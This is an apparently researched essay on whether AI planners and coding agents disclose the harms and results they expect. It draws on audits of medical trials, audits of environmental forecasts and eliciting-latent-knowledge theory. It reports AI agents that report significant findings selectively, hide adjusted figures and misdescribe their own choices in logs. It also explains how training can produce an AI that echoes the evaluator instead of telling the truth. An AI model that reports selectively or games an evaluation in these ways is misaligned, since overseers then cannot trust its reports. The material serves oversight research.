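Readers would have struggled to notice this. People with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field reviewed summaries of 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each. For 31 of the 40, at least two of the three reviewers found no major error. Each summary showed them one reasonable analysis, without the other 99 that the agent could have reported.

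Newer models may no longer show the effect. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich repeated the immigration experiment in *Inference After Coding Agents* (November 2026). With Sonnet 4.6, they got much the same result as Miao and colleagues. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent with a view for or against immigration reported a significant result that supported its view.

### Significant findings from data with no effect

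The newer models still selected results when the request itself pressured them. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. They told agents that a team needed one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study, and let the agents choose the outcome and the analysis.

Researchers usually call such a finding significant if its p-value is 5% or less. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real effect. An agent that chose its analysis in advance would therefore get a significant result from about 5% of these datasets. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one from 54% of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol from 88% and GPT-6-Luna from 98%.

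The analyses that GPT-6-Luna chose were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran them on fresh data, the analyses gave significant results about 5% of the time, as they should. The false findings came from trying many analyses on one dataset and reporting a favourable one. In a similar test with a fake treatment and real data from a workplace wellness study, GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in all 34 datasets.

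The agents partly disclosed what they had done. Three of the four models nearly always adjusted their significant findings for the number of analyses they had tried, and GPT-6-Luna adjusted 58% of its own. But the adjusted figure appeared in the opening of only 7% to 25% of these reports, depending on the model. A reader who stopped there would usually have seen only the unadjusted figure, which was more impressive.

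In another setting, Sonnet 5.5 refused to report selectively. Gunsilius and colleagues asked agents for the "most statistically compelling finding" they could justify using data from a 1994 study by David Card and Alan Krueger, which compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. Sonnet wrote that choosing the smallest of about 30 p-values "would overstate the evidence", and it reported the same analysis whether or not the result was significant.

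Recognising the famous study probably doesn't explain Sonnet's behaviour. Sonnet mentioned the study in 19% of its runs, but it behaved in nearly the same way when the researchers disguised the data. It may have refused the request for statistical significance because it was so blatant, while the request for a compelling finding sounded innocent. If so, a planner could look more honest in a test that openly invites it to hide harms than it would be when it is merely seeking approval.

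### Rerunning the agent to measure its selection

An agent's own description of its choices isn't reliable. In one analysis, GPT-6-Luna tested six outcomes and described the extra tests in its log as a check and "not a result-driven decision". It then chose the outcome with the clearest effect. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore developed a way to measure selection from what an agent does when the data change.

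Suppose an agent reports an analysis with a p-value of u. The researchers keep the program that the agent wrote for this analysis and run it on many smaller random samples of the data. They sort the samples into favourable ones, where the p-value is u or lower, and unfavourable ones, where it is higher. They then give samples from each group to fresh copies of the agent, with the original instructions, and count how often the copies choose the same analysis. Let a₁ be the share that do so on favourable samples and a₀ the share on unfavourable ones. The corrected p-value is

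u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀).

The formula can be understood by considering many datasets with no real effect. A fraction u of them will be favourable by chance. The agent will report this analysis on a share a₁ of the favourable datasets and a share a₀ of the rest. The formula gives the proportion of favourable datasets among all those on which the agent would report this analysis. If the agent ignores how favourable the result is, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value stays at u. If it prefers favourable results, the corrected p-value is higher.

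On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6-Luna reported that the increase had raised employment by about three workers per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025. Copies of the agent chose this analysis on 12.6% of favourable samples and 7.2% of unfavourable ones. The formula raises the p-value to 0.043, which is still significant. But the number of copies was limited, so the corrected p-value could have been as high as 0.052.

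In simulations, the correction cut the rate of false findings in GPT-6-Luna's analyses of the ineffective employment programme from 98% to 5.1%. It also made real effects harder to detect. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test found an effect in 49.5% of datasets, compared with 78.8% for a test fixed in advance. For a rise of 9.6 points, the figures were 87.9% and 99.0%.

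The method assumes that the agent behaves similarly on small samples and on the full data, and that it chooses the same analysis often enough for the researchers to count. It also assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately, which Gunsilius and colleagues call "trust your agent". Accurate description is a lot to assume of an agent suspected of concealment, although they used a stronger model to check the descriptions in the minimum-wage study.

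The correction also starts from something the agent reported. An auditor could use it to check whether the hospital's planner mentions queues mainly when it expects them to shrink, but not to discover that the planner had left out the clinics. An auditor who already suspected that omission could rerun the planner on altered versions of the network's data, some in which the clinics should gain appointments and others in which they should lose them. A planner that recorded the gains but not the losses would be reporting selectively. This would come close to the missing direct test without the auditor needing to see the planner's private forecasts.

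### Misleading people with true statements

A selective prediction record can mislead people even though it contains nothing false, and researchers have rarely measured how often language models mislead people in this way. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 50 benchmarks (standard tests) of deception in language models. It distinguishes fabrication (stating something false) from omission and from "pragmatic distortion" (misleading people with true statements). All 50 benchmarks test for fabrication, but only nine test for omission. Three address pragmatic distortion, but none as its main subject.

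These numbers describe what researchers have tested, so they don't measure how often models make misleading true statements. Shi and colleagues explain that such tests are difficult to build. To test for omission, researchers have to specify what the model should have said, and to test for pragmatic distortion, they have to judge what a reader would infer. Smyth and colleagues got around the first difficulty by keeping a list of the files, but there is no such list for the effects of a hospital plan.

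### From finished work to forecasts

Omission could be more common in forecasts than in reports of finished work, for two reasons. First, it may be harder to detect. A coding agent that hides that it didn't read a file can be caught because the log shows which files it opened, but a forecast that a planner never recorded may leave no trace. Second, the planner has a better excuse. Whether the agent read the file is a matter of fact, while a 40% chance of more readmissions might seem too uncertain to mention.

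Other differences could make planners more candid. In a long session, a coding agent may lose track of what it has done, which probably explains some of its false claims. A planner that writes its record right after making its forecasts has less to keep track of. An unread file reflects badly on the agent's own work, whereas lost clinic appointments harm other people, and developers train language models to warn users about harm. The planner might therefore mention the clinics even if it would have kept quiet about skipping a file.

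In the studies of coding agents, the closest thing to a forecast is the plan an agent states before it starts. In the SWE-chat sessions, agents dropped an average of 28% of their planned steps, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that departing from the plan made no difference to whether a developer later had to correct the code. But these plans list intended actions rather than predicted outcomes, so a side effect such as the lost appointments would not appear in them.

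## What do audits of medical trials and environmental forecasts show?

People were writing down expected outcomes for others to check long before AI planners existed. Medical researchers list what a trial will measure before it begins. Government agencies and companies forecast the side effects of a dam, road or mine before anyone approves it. Outsiders have since compared the trial lists with what the researchers published, and the forecasts with what happened.

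### Registering a trial's outcomes

A clinical trial usually measures many outcomes, such as pain, survival and days in hospital. Even if the treatment does nothing, a trial with 14 independent outcomes has a 51% chance of at least one statistically significant result. Researchers who published only the significant results would mislead their readers.

To prevent this, researchers enter their outcomes in a public registry, such as the American site ClinicalTrials.gov, before the trial starts. They name one or two primary outcomes, on which the trial's main conclusion depends, and any number of secondary ones. The registry dates each entry, so anyone can later compare it with the published article.

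When researchers register an outcome, they promise to measure it but don't predict the result, so they commit to less than a planner does with a forecast. They still choose which outcomes to register, just as the hospital's planner chooses which effects to forecast.

### What five leading journals left out

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a checklist under which authors should report every outcome they specified in advance and declare any changes. For each of the 67 trials, the team found the last list of outcomes written before the trial began, then searched the article for each one. If a trial's authors had declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported.

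The researchers had specified 915 outcomes, and 386 of them (42%) appeared nowhere in the articles. The articles also contained 365 new outcomes that the authors didn't identify as new. 80% of primary outcomes appeared somewhere in the articles, compared with 55% of secondary outcomes.

These totals depend on how an auditor counts. In one trial, researchers measured depression and anxiety repeatedly over two years without specifying the times in advance. Goldacre and colleagues counted each measurement as a separate outcome and found 21 undeclared additions. The trial's researchers replied that this exaggerated the problem. An auditor calculating the coverage of the hospital's prediction record would face the same difficulty, since lost appointments at two clinics could be counted as one effect or two.

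Goldacre and colleagues then tested whether the journals would correct the articles. They sent a letter about each of the 58 trials with undeclared discrepancies, listing them without speculating about motives. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 they received. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days, and the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* accepted all seven they received, at least online.

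Some editors disagreed with the rule their journals had endorsed. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that they used their own judgement about which outcomes to report, and editors at *Annals* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect a trial's main results.

Goldacre and colleagues analysed replies to the published letters from twenty groups of authors in a companion paper. Some authors said they had settled their outcomes before anyone saw the results. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of picking favourable outcomes, although CONSORT still required them to declare the change. Others cited a protocol (the detailed plan for a trial) that wasn't public and listed different outcomes from the registry. Authors who have several lists can choose afterwards which one to be judged by. Some argued that readers should trust researchers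 to decide what was worth reporting.

A public record made the omissions easy to prove, but most of the articles went uncorrected. Checking each trial also took one to seven hours. A hospital network that asks for prediction records would need someone with the time to check them and the authority to act on the findings.

### How often researchers switch outcomes, and in whose favour

Outcome switching remains common. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026), a non-systematic literature review, cites a pooled analysis of 89 articles from 2023. The analysis estimated that about a third of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome and 50% to 75% had one in a secondary outcome.

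Commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation. Pool, Ruiz del Portal Luyten and colleagues (2024), in *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials*, examined a field in which industry helped fund only 23% of the registered trials. They still found discrepancies in primary outcomes in 48% of publications and in secondary outcomes in 73%. Researchers also registered 37% of the trials late, including 13% registered only after the trial had finished. A list of outcomes registered after a trial doesn't prevent researchers from picking outcomes by their results. An approver can easily avoid this problem by refusing to consider a plan until the AI planner has submitted its record.

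Researchers may have had a good reason for changing an outcome, so a discrepancy doesn't prove that they were hiding bad news. But the direction of the discrepancies suggests that researchers were choosing outcomes by their results, though the strength of this evidence varies. Prieto and colleagues describe one study in which 19 of 23 discrepancies favoured significant results, and another in which 54 of 82 did. A study of 82 stroke trials published between 2020 and 2022 found that researchers tended to drop or downgrade outcomes with negative results and to add or promote outcomes with positive ones.

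Prieto and colleagues also report a study that found a low risk of selective reporting in most of the trials it could check. The research team looked for the original registrations or protocols of 600 trials drawn from systematic reviews. The team found these records for only 123 trials, but judged that 110 of them had no risk of selective reporting of the primary outcome and that only six had a high risk. Researchers who keep good records may also be more careful, so the risk could be higher in the other 477 trials. Even so, the result shows that many researchers report their primary outcome faithfully when a public record exists.

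Researchers can also keep an outcome's name but change its meaning. Prieto and colleagues describe a team that reanalysed a single trial using eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratios ranged from 0.23, a large reduction in bleeding, to 0.94, almost none, where 1 would mean the treatment made no difference. A registry entry that said only "bleeding" would have been compatible with all eight definitions. If the hospital's planner forecast "better access to care", it could likewise choose a favourable measure of access a year later.

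### Harms that nobody registered

COMPare could identify missing outcomes because the researchers had registered them. If researchers neither register nor publish a harm, an auditor who compares registered outcomes with published ones finds no discrepancy. The planner's forecast about the rural clinics is also missing from both records, so this kind of audit would not detect the omission.

Studies suggest that researchers often don't list harms in advance. *Recording harms in randomised controlled trials of behaviour change interventions* cites a review of 151 protocols for trials of programmes that aim to change people's behaviour. Only 22 listed any expected harms, and only four of those explained how the researchers had identified them. Researchers running drug trials can consult manufacturers' summaries of a drug's possible harms, but those testing a behaviour programme have to work out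 the possible harms themselves, as does anyone reviewing a new hospital schedule.

*Assessing the Completeness of Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* (Camasso, Herring and colleagues, 2026) found a similar figure for knee-replacement surgery. Of 92 registered trials, only 14 (15%) listed adverse events, meaning any medical problems during the trial, as an outcome. However, 90 of the 92 entries used ClinicalTrials.gov's separate table for adverse events, so most of the trials that didn't list them as an outcome still reported them. Unlike the hospital's board, the form prompts researchers to report harms even when they didn't name any in advance.

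Researchers may also leave harms out of the published article. According to *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer*, 39% of the trials it examined gave no information on harms and another 48% gave incomplete information. The reports often did not explain how the researchers had collected the information. This omission matters because how researchers look for harms affects how many they find, according to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols.

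None of these studies can distinguish an omitted effect from an unforeseen one. In the other 129 behaviour-change protocols, researchers might have expected harms and left them out, never thought about harms, or considered the question and found nothing worth listing. Some selection is also sensible. *Recommendations on recording harms in randomised controlled trials of behaviour change interventions* warns that staff can spend too much time recording irrelevant events, and suggests giving priority to the most plausible, serious and important harms. The people testing the programme make that choice, so the guidance also expects them to explain how the programme could cause each harm.

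### What a rule about deaths changed

A stricter US rule that took effect in January 2017 requires researchers running many kinds of trial to report deaths and other harms on ClinicalTrials.gov, but it doesn't apply to journal articles. Camasso and colleagues compared 60 knee-replacement trials that started before that date with 32 that started after it.

| What researchers reported | Before the rule (60 trials) | After the rule (32 trials) |
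|---|---|---|
| Number of deaths, in the registry | 37 (62%) | 31 (97%) |
| Number of deaths, in the article | 8 (13%) | 7 (22%) |
| Serious adverse events, in the registry | 28 (47%) | 15 (47%) |
| Serious adverse events, in the article | 12 (20%) | 10 (31%) |

After the rule, almost every registry entry gave the number of deaths, but 78% of the articles still left it out. Researchers apparently had the figure and reported it where they had to. Surgeons who read only the articles would rarely have seen it.

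However, most of the missing figures were zeros. Of the 31 later registry entries that gave a number of deaths, 28 reported none and three reported at least one. Three articles also reported at least one death, possibly for the same three trials, in which case the articles omitted no deaths. For the earlier trials, six registry entries and four articles reported deaths. The articles were very incomplete, but there is little evidence in these figures that many authors were hiding deaths.

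Concealment is a more plausible explanation for mismatched counts of serious adverse events, such as dangerous infections. In 36 of the 92 trials, the registry listed more patients with such events than the article did, while the article listed more in only three. Prieto and colleagues describe the same imbalance across medicine. In a comparison of 110 trials, 38 had conflicting counts of serious adverse events, and the registry count was higher in 33. Authors may leave out minor or rare events to save space, but errors and word limits alone would not explain why articles so rarely have the higher count unless authors were cutting harms in particular.

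The rule may not fully explain the change in reporting of deaths. The later group contained a larger share of trials under federal regulation (27 of 32, compared with 36 of 60), and reporting might have improved anyway. The share of entries covering serious adverse events didn't change, and when Camasso and colleagues combined seven kinds of harm reporting into one score, they found no significant shift in 2017. But the rise in reporting of deaths, from 62% to 97%, is large, and the number of deaths is the easiest figure to define. A board could similarly require every record to give the number of lost clinic appointments.

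### Environmental forecasts in the United States

Environmental impact statements are closer to a planner's prediction record because they contain forecasts. Since 1970, American federal agencies have had to write one before going ahead with a major project. In the first decade, 75 agencies wrote 10,475 of them. The agency that wants the project also prepares the forecasts, so it has much the same reason to leave out bad news as the hospital's planner.

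In the 1980s, researchers audited 29 of these statements, which contained 1,105 forecasts for projects such as dams, highways, power stations and housing. They chose a range of impacts from each project, looked for existing data on what had happened, and rated how well 239 impacts matched the forecasts.

| Result | Impacts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the forecast, or arguably accurate | 69 | 29% |
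| Within the range of a vague forecast | 64 | 27% |
| No effect, as forecast, or an obvious or still pending effect | 21 | 9% |
| Wrong size, disputed or otherwise doubtful | 62 | 26% |
| Clearly inconsistent with the forecast | 15 | 6% |
| Unanticipated, or badly understated | 8 | 3% |

Few forecasts were plainly wrong. One exception came from a statement about a housing development next to a firing range in Virginia. The statement said there was "no possibility" of bullets overshooting the range, but in 1983 a group of military police sprayed several houses and gardens with a few dozen stray bullets.

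Almost as many forecasts held up because they were vague as because they were accurate. One statement, about new apartment blocks in St. Paul, Minnesota, included a forecast that the school system had enough capacity for the extra pupils. The local school had about 300 pupils at the time and had once had almost 600, so the forecast would have held whether the number of pupils fell slightly or doubled. The forecast was still sensible for the people deciding on the project, who mainly needed to know whether the children would have places.

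These statements were usually vague. Fewer than a quarter of the 1,105 forecasts contained numbers for the expected effect, and only one gave a numerical probability, so an auditor could not have calculated a Brier score for the rest. When the writers stated how important an effect would be, they called it insignificant about seven times as often as they called it moderate or highly significant. These ratings may be accurate, since most effects of most projects are small, but an agency that wanted approval would also write this way.

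### Few unlisted harms

The team found very few effects that the statements had missed, which is the audit's most important finding for prediction records. Besides comparing forecasts with data, the team interviewed 120 people who knew the projects, partly to ask about significant impacts that nobody had forecast. It found three, two of which were minor and beneficial. The third was harmful: dredging in Tacoma Harbour, in Washington State, had stirred up toxic sediment. Studies did not reveal that the sediment was toxic until after the agency had written its statement, so the agency probably did not foresee this effect.

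The team found five more impacts, four of them harmful, that the statements had understated so badly that it didn't count them as properly anticipated. In one case, the Environmental Protection Agency had predicted the impact in its comments, but the Army Corps of Engineers, which was responsible for the project, had flatly denied it. The Corps's forecast was false, but a reader of the statement could at least see that the two agencies disagreed.

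Across 29 projects, the auditors found only five harms that were missing from the forecasts or badly understated, and none looks like a clear case of an agency leaving out a harm it expected. The agencies had a motive and plenty of opportunity to hide harms, so these results are evidence against the worry that people who write their own forecasts will routinely hide serious ones.

The method could have missed impacts that the statements left out. The team selected most of the impacts it studied from the statements and relied on interviews to find any others. It held 120 interviews for 29 projects, or about four per project. It also depended on data that others had already collected, which were so poor that it couldn't find adequate information on 29% of the impacts it looked into, even though it knew what to look for. Biological effects were especially hard to measure, and a slow decline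 in a fish population might not have come up in an interview.

If the auditors found only one in ten of the missing or badly understated harms, the true number would be 50, or slightly less than two per project. The average statement contained 38 forecasts, so the statements would still have covered about 96% of a list combining the forecasts with these harms. That figure overstates their coverage, because it gives every effect equal weight and counts several forecasts about one subject separately. Two missing harms per project could matter a great deal if they were the worst ones. But the interviews would probably have revealed something as conspicuous as a clinic closing, so the finding is reassuring about large, visible harms, though less so about slow or scattered ones.

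The agencies also had reasons to be thorough that the hospital's planner lacks. Other agencies and the public could comment on each draft, and judges sometimes ruled a statement legally inadequate, so leaving out an obvious harm could delay a project more than admitting it would. Agencies could protect themselves by mentioning every subject while keeping the forecasts vague to avoid commitment. The audit's results fit this explanation well, since the statements covered a great many subjects in imprecise terms.

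### The British predictions that nobody could check

A later British audit reached similar conclusions. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, examined 865 predictions from 28 projects, using site visits, interviews and documents. They could check 488 of the predictions (56%) and judged 79% of those accurate or nearly accurate. They found only six impacts that nobody had predicted.

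The 79% applies only to the 488 predictions that auditors could check. They couldn't check the other 377, mainly because data were missing, the wording was vague or ambiguous, or the outcome depended on time. They confirmed that 383 of all 865 predictions, or 44%, were at least nearly accurate. If all the uncheckable predictions were also accurate, the share would be 88%.

Vague wording is another way for a forecaster to choose which forecasts count. The hospital's planner could have listed the lost appointments as "some adjustment to rural services", and an auditor would have set the entry aside as impossible to judge. The British figures don't show that the writers were vague on purpose. But an auditor who reports accuracy only for checkable forecasts gives forecasters no reason to be precise, and should also report how many forecasts could not be checked.

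Wood and colleagues found six unpredicted impacts, which supports the American finding, although site visits and interviews would tend to miss the same slow or scattered effects. The two audits found few surprises despite covering different countries, with different laws and methods. If forecasters usually concealed the worst effects of their projects, we would expect more of those effects to have come to light.

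### Harms outside the frame

Part of the explanation may be that impact statements mention a harm but leave out its worst effects. Singh, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally*, reviewed 68 recent statements from seven countries. They compared the methods with current science rather than checking the forecasts against results, so their study can reveal gaps that would not have shown up in either audit.

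Mines provide the clearest example. When water and air reach certain exposed rock, they produce acid that can pollute streams for decades or centuries after a mine closes. Nine of the statements concerned mines with this risk. All nine discussed it and planned ways to prevent or treat it, but only one assessed the effects for as long as the scientific literature suggests they can last. Most covered no more than four years after closure.

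Scientists have long known about this kind of pollution, so the writers probably did too. They may have believed their treatment plans would work, but Singh and colleagues cite reviews showing that such treatments often fail without continued upkeep. An auditor who visited five years after closure might find clean water and mark the forecast as accurate. The hospital's planner could likewise appear accurate by forecasting clinic appointments for only the first month, before the nurses had to start making follow-up visits.

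The statements' writers also tend to stop rating harms as significant once they count planned mitigation, meaning measures to prevent or reduce the harm. In 13 of the statements, they judged how significant each impact would be both before and after mitigation. They rated 447 impacts with planned mitigation as significant before taking the mitigation into account, and only 22 afterward. Singh and colleagues found no statement in which the writers assessed both how well the measures would work and how uncertain that was.

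The American auditors found that agencies generally carried out the mitigation they had promised, but this doesn't show that the measures worked. If the hospital's planner wrote that the network would "monitor rural services", an auditor could confirm that the monitoring took place even if rural patients were losing appointments.

Statements are weakest on effects that build up across several projects. Only 4% explicitly considered whether such effects might strengthen or weaken one another. The median statement reported no significant cumulative impacts and only two significant impacts from the project itself. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the counts may be low because companies drop their most damaging plans before preparing a statement. Their evidence can't show whether the writers underestimated the harms or the projects were mostly benign. At the time of the study, governments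 had approved 78% of the projects, rejected 4%, and were still considering the rest.

These gaps fall between omitting an effect and forecasting it vaguely. All nine statements mention mine drainage, so someone checking them against a list of topics would conclude that coverage was complete. But the statements leave out the later decades, when most of the damage might occur.

### Why AI planners may be harder to audit

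The trials and statements come from established professions that know from long experience what can go wrong. A surgeon reading about a knee operation expects to see infections and blood clots listed, and notices if they are missing. The Environmental Protection Agency employed people who understood Corps of Engineers projects, so it could predict an impact that the Corps denied. An AI planner may propose something that no profession has tried, or a combination of changes to staffing, transport and purchasing that no single expert understands. A board would then have less idea which harms should be listed.

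Medical researchers also share a checklist, CONSORT, whose current version has 30 items (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, 2025). Under two of these items, researchers should report important changes to the trial, with reasons, and all harms or unintended events in each group. COMPare and the knee-replacement trials show that authors often ignore such rules, but readers can at least use the rules to see what is missing. Hospital discharge plans have no equivalent checklist that the board could hold the planner to.

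The biggest difference between human and AI planners may be how fast they can search. A research team spends years on one trial and, going by the trials in COMPare, specifies about 14 outcomes. An agency compares a handful of routes for a road. Unlike either of them, an AI planner could try thousands of combinations of project and forecast to find the one a reviewer will like best. The earlier example of the three discharge plans shows how such a search can favour plans whose harms fall outside the list. The American and British audits found few surprises, but the people whose plans they checked had far fewer ways to arrange them around the forecasts.

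Trials have another protection because researchers follow every patient. If a patient dies after a knee replacement, someone will usually record the death, even if nobody predicted it. The 2017 rule could work because researchers already had the figure and only had to enter it. Nobody follows the patients of two rural clinics to check the effects of a discharge plan, so if a rule required the network to report lost appointments a year later, somebody would first have to count them.

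## Can an AI be trained to volunteer the harms it expects?

Counting lost appointments reveals the harm only after a year, but the hospital's planner already expects the loss before the plan begins. If developers could train it to report what it expects, the board would learn that the clinics were at risk in time to protect them. Most research in this area tries to make AI systems answer questions honestly, which is already hard, but the board also needs the planner to report harms that nobody has asked about.

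### A diamond that only looks safe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The AI searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these actions might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look just as good. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense have information that the camera no longer shows the real room, and this information would change people's minds about the plan.

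The obvious remedy is to add a "reporter", which uses the predictor's computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers could train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. But two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's internal prediction into human terms, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer. If a thief steals the diamond and fools the camera, the direct translator would report the theft, but the human simulator would answer that the diamond is safe.

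Christiano and colleagues thought training might well produce the direct translator, because the predictor already understands the situation and translating may be the most natural way to answer, but they found no guarantee that it would. If the people who supply the training answers ever make a mistake, training will favour the human simulator, because it copies the mistake. They tried richer training data and various ways of favouring honest reporters, and found a possible failure in each. They hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or an understanding of why the problem is hard.

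### What the impossibility theorem proves

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives one explanation of the difficulty. It describes the world as variables linked by cause and effect. Developers can observe only some of them. A question asks for the value of one variable, and an answer is honest if it gives the value the AI considers most likely. An honest answer can still be false, as when a football referee makes a wrong decision because he trusts a linesman who has made a mistake.

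Friedl and colleagues define a training strategy as an objective, a procedure for collecting data from the situations available for training, and an algorithm that takes an initial AI and the data and produces a trained AI. The objective rewards or penalises the AI's answers and can depend only on variables the developers observe. An evaluator marks each answer by comparing it with the evaluator's own best guess. Friedl and colleagues call an AI that always gives this best guess an "evaluation simulator", a more general name for the human simulator.

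Suppose the hospital network trains its planner by asking about the effects of past plans, and an auditor marks the answers.

| Question | What happened | What the auditor believes | Honest answer | Simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did queues shorten? | They did | They did | Yes | Yes |
| Were fewer operations cancelled? | They were | They were | Yes | Yes |
| Did the plan cost the clinics appointments? | It did | It didn't | Yes | No |

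An honest planner and a simulator both get full marks if training includes only the first two questions, but the simulator scores higher if training also includes the third.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI capable enough to maximise its reward will be dishonest. An auditor who never hears from the clinics, and so always marks "no effect" as correct, makes this sort of mistake. Random mistakes do less damage, because the AI can't predict them and may still do best by being honest.

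The other theorem, which gives the paper its title, concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training strategy doesn't favor any of the AIs that perform perfectly in training over the others, it may produce the simulator. The proof compares two goals, telling the truth and agreeing with the evaluator. Both reward the same answers throughout training, so the feedback can't distinguish between them, but they reward different answers when the evaluator is wrong.

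This result is weaker than the title suggests. It shows that we can't be certain training will produce an honest AI, but not how likely training is to fail. Training might produce honest AIs nearly every time, and only experiments could show whether it does.

The Brier score doesn't solve the problem, because no one can score a forecast until someone has observed the outcome. Friedl and colleagues add that a scoring rule rewards honesty in each forecast it scores, whereas they want an AI that stays honest even when its reward doesn't depend on the answer.

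### Ways around the theorem

The theorem applies to training strategies that judge an AI only by its behaviour and have no preference among AIs that behave equally well. Developers could therefore avoid its conclusion by using feedback about the AI's internal computations. Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability methods, which try to identify what those computations represent, but leave this to future work. If such a method showed that the planner assigned a 98% chance to the clinics' loss while answering "no effect", developers could penalise the answer without waiting for the outcome.

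Developers could also try to make the evaluator reliable in more situations. A network could run trial plans in which staff counted clinic appointments, so that honest answers about clinics earned full marks. But the network would have to know in advance what to count.

The framework also makes the simplifying assumption that people and the AI share one set of variables, so every question has a clear meaning for both. The theorem about predictable mistakes assumes that an answer affects only the AI's reward, but a forecast read by a hospital board can affect whether the plan goes ahead.

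### Answering a question and volunteering a fact

Suppose researchers overcame these difficulties and built a planner that answered every question honestly. If the board asked only about the nine benefits, the planner could answer honestly and never mention the clinics. It would still satisfy Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty, which applies only to the answers a planner gives.

A planner can meet this definition without disclosing a harm, even when somebody asks about it. The planner gives readmissions a 40% chance of rising, so it considers "no rise" the most likely outcome. Under the definition, its honest answer to "Will readmissions rise?" is no. Friedl and colleagues say the definition would need changing for questions about probabilities, so a board should ask how likely a rise is rather than whether one will happen.

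Christiano and colleagues also limit themselves to what they call narrow elicitation, meaning honest answers to questions that people already understand. They accept that important events may be happening that people have no way to ask about. In one of their examples, Alice asks Bob to pick a number between 1 and 10, and tiny machines in his brain make him say 7. People normally explain such a choice only by chance, so Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the AI's explanation. But if Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris", people would normally explain that he learned it. If a machine had worked out the answer and made him say it, the AI would be wrong to claim that Bob had learned it in school.

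"Randomness" is a reasonable translation into human terms, but it leaves out the machines, which sometimes matter most. Suppose Bob chairs the hospital's board and settles tied votes by picking a number. The machines could tilt every pick towards approval, and if the AI described each pick as random, nobody would learn that the machines were deciding the votes. A question about the whole series, such as whether Bob's picks favour one side, would reveal the pattern in terms that people understand, but somebody would have to think of asking it.

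Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation is enough for safety. They argue that people know to ask whether they are alive and healthy, and that if AI systems keep them safe, they can leave harder questions to their wiser future selves. This argument is more convincing for catastrophes than for the clinic, because the board understands appointments and could easily ask about them but has no particular reason to.

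The board could instead ask one general question: "Does this plan have any effect that would change our decision?" In the diamond example, asking whether the camera shows what is really happening similarly covers every kind of tampering. The board's question is harder to train on because its answer depends on what the board values as well as on what will happen. The evaluator would also have to know which effects belonged in the answer, and a simulator would list only the effects the evaluator already knew about.

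The question also assumes that a harm is worth volunteering only if it would change the board's decision. This rule can miss harms that would change the decision only in combination. In the earlier comparison of three plans, discharging patients earlier had benefits worth 8 and harms worth 4, while the version with two extra nurses was worth 5 overall. Suppose the harms worth 4 are four separate ones, each worth 1. Learning about any one of them would leave the first plan ahead, at 7 against 5, but learning about all four would put it behind, at 4 against 5. A planner that checked each harm separately would mention none of them. The rule also fails patients whose interests the board ignores, since no fact about them would change its decision. A fixed threshold, such as any harm with at least a 5% chance of affecting 100 patients, avoids both problems but would miss the 2% chance of a death.

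### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Developers could get forecasts of harm from a system that gains nothing by distorting them, instead of trying to make the planner disclose the harms it expects. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed set of data. The paper provides requirements and proofs rather than a finished system.

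Their method separates facts from claims. If a hospital's press release says that waiting times fell, the data would record that the hospital said so, and the predictor would have to estimate whether it was true. People can then ask the predictor what is true rather than what somebody would say. Training is also "consequence-invariant", meaning it never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its forecasts. Later outcomes can enter the data for a future training run, but only as facts to explain.

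This would remove both pressures that shape the hospital planner's record. The predictor wouldn't gain from a board's approval, and it couldn't improve its score by skipping uncertain questions, because it wouldn't choose the questions in its training. It would have no reason to give anything but its best estimate when asked about the clinics.

It is less certain whether the predictor would avoid becoming a simulator. Friedl and colleagues say that their results apply to an earlier version of this proposal. Bengio and colleagues reply that facts usually explain many different claims, so a predictor that represents the facts will account for its data more compactly than one that imitates speakers. If so, training would favor the first kind. But they describe this as an assumption to test, and acknowledge that they have only partly solved the problem of latent knowledge, in which the predictor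 might hold beliefs that it can't express in words.

### The harm that somebody has to name

In this proposal, the predictor can also act as a guardrail. Designers name a harmful event, and the predictor estimates how much an action would raise the chance of that event compared with doing nothing. If the increase is too large, the guardrail blocks the action.

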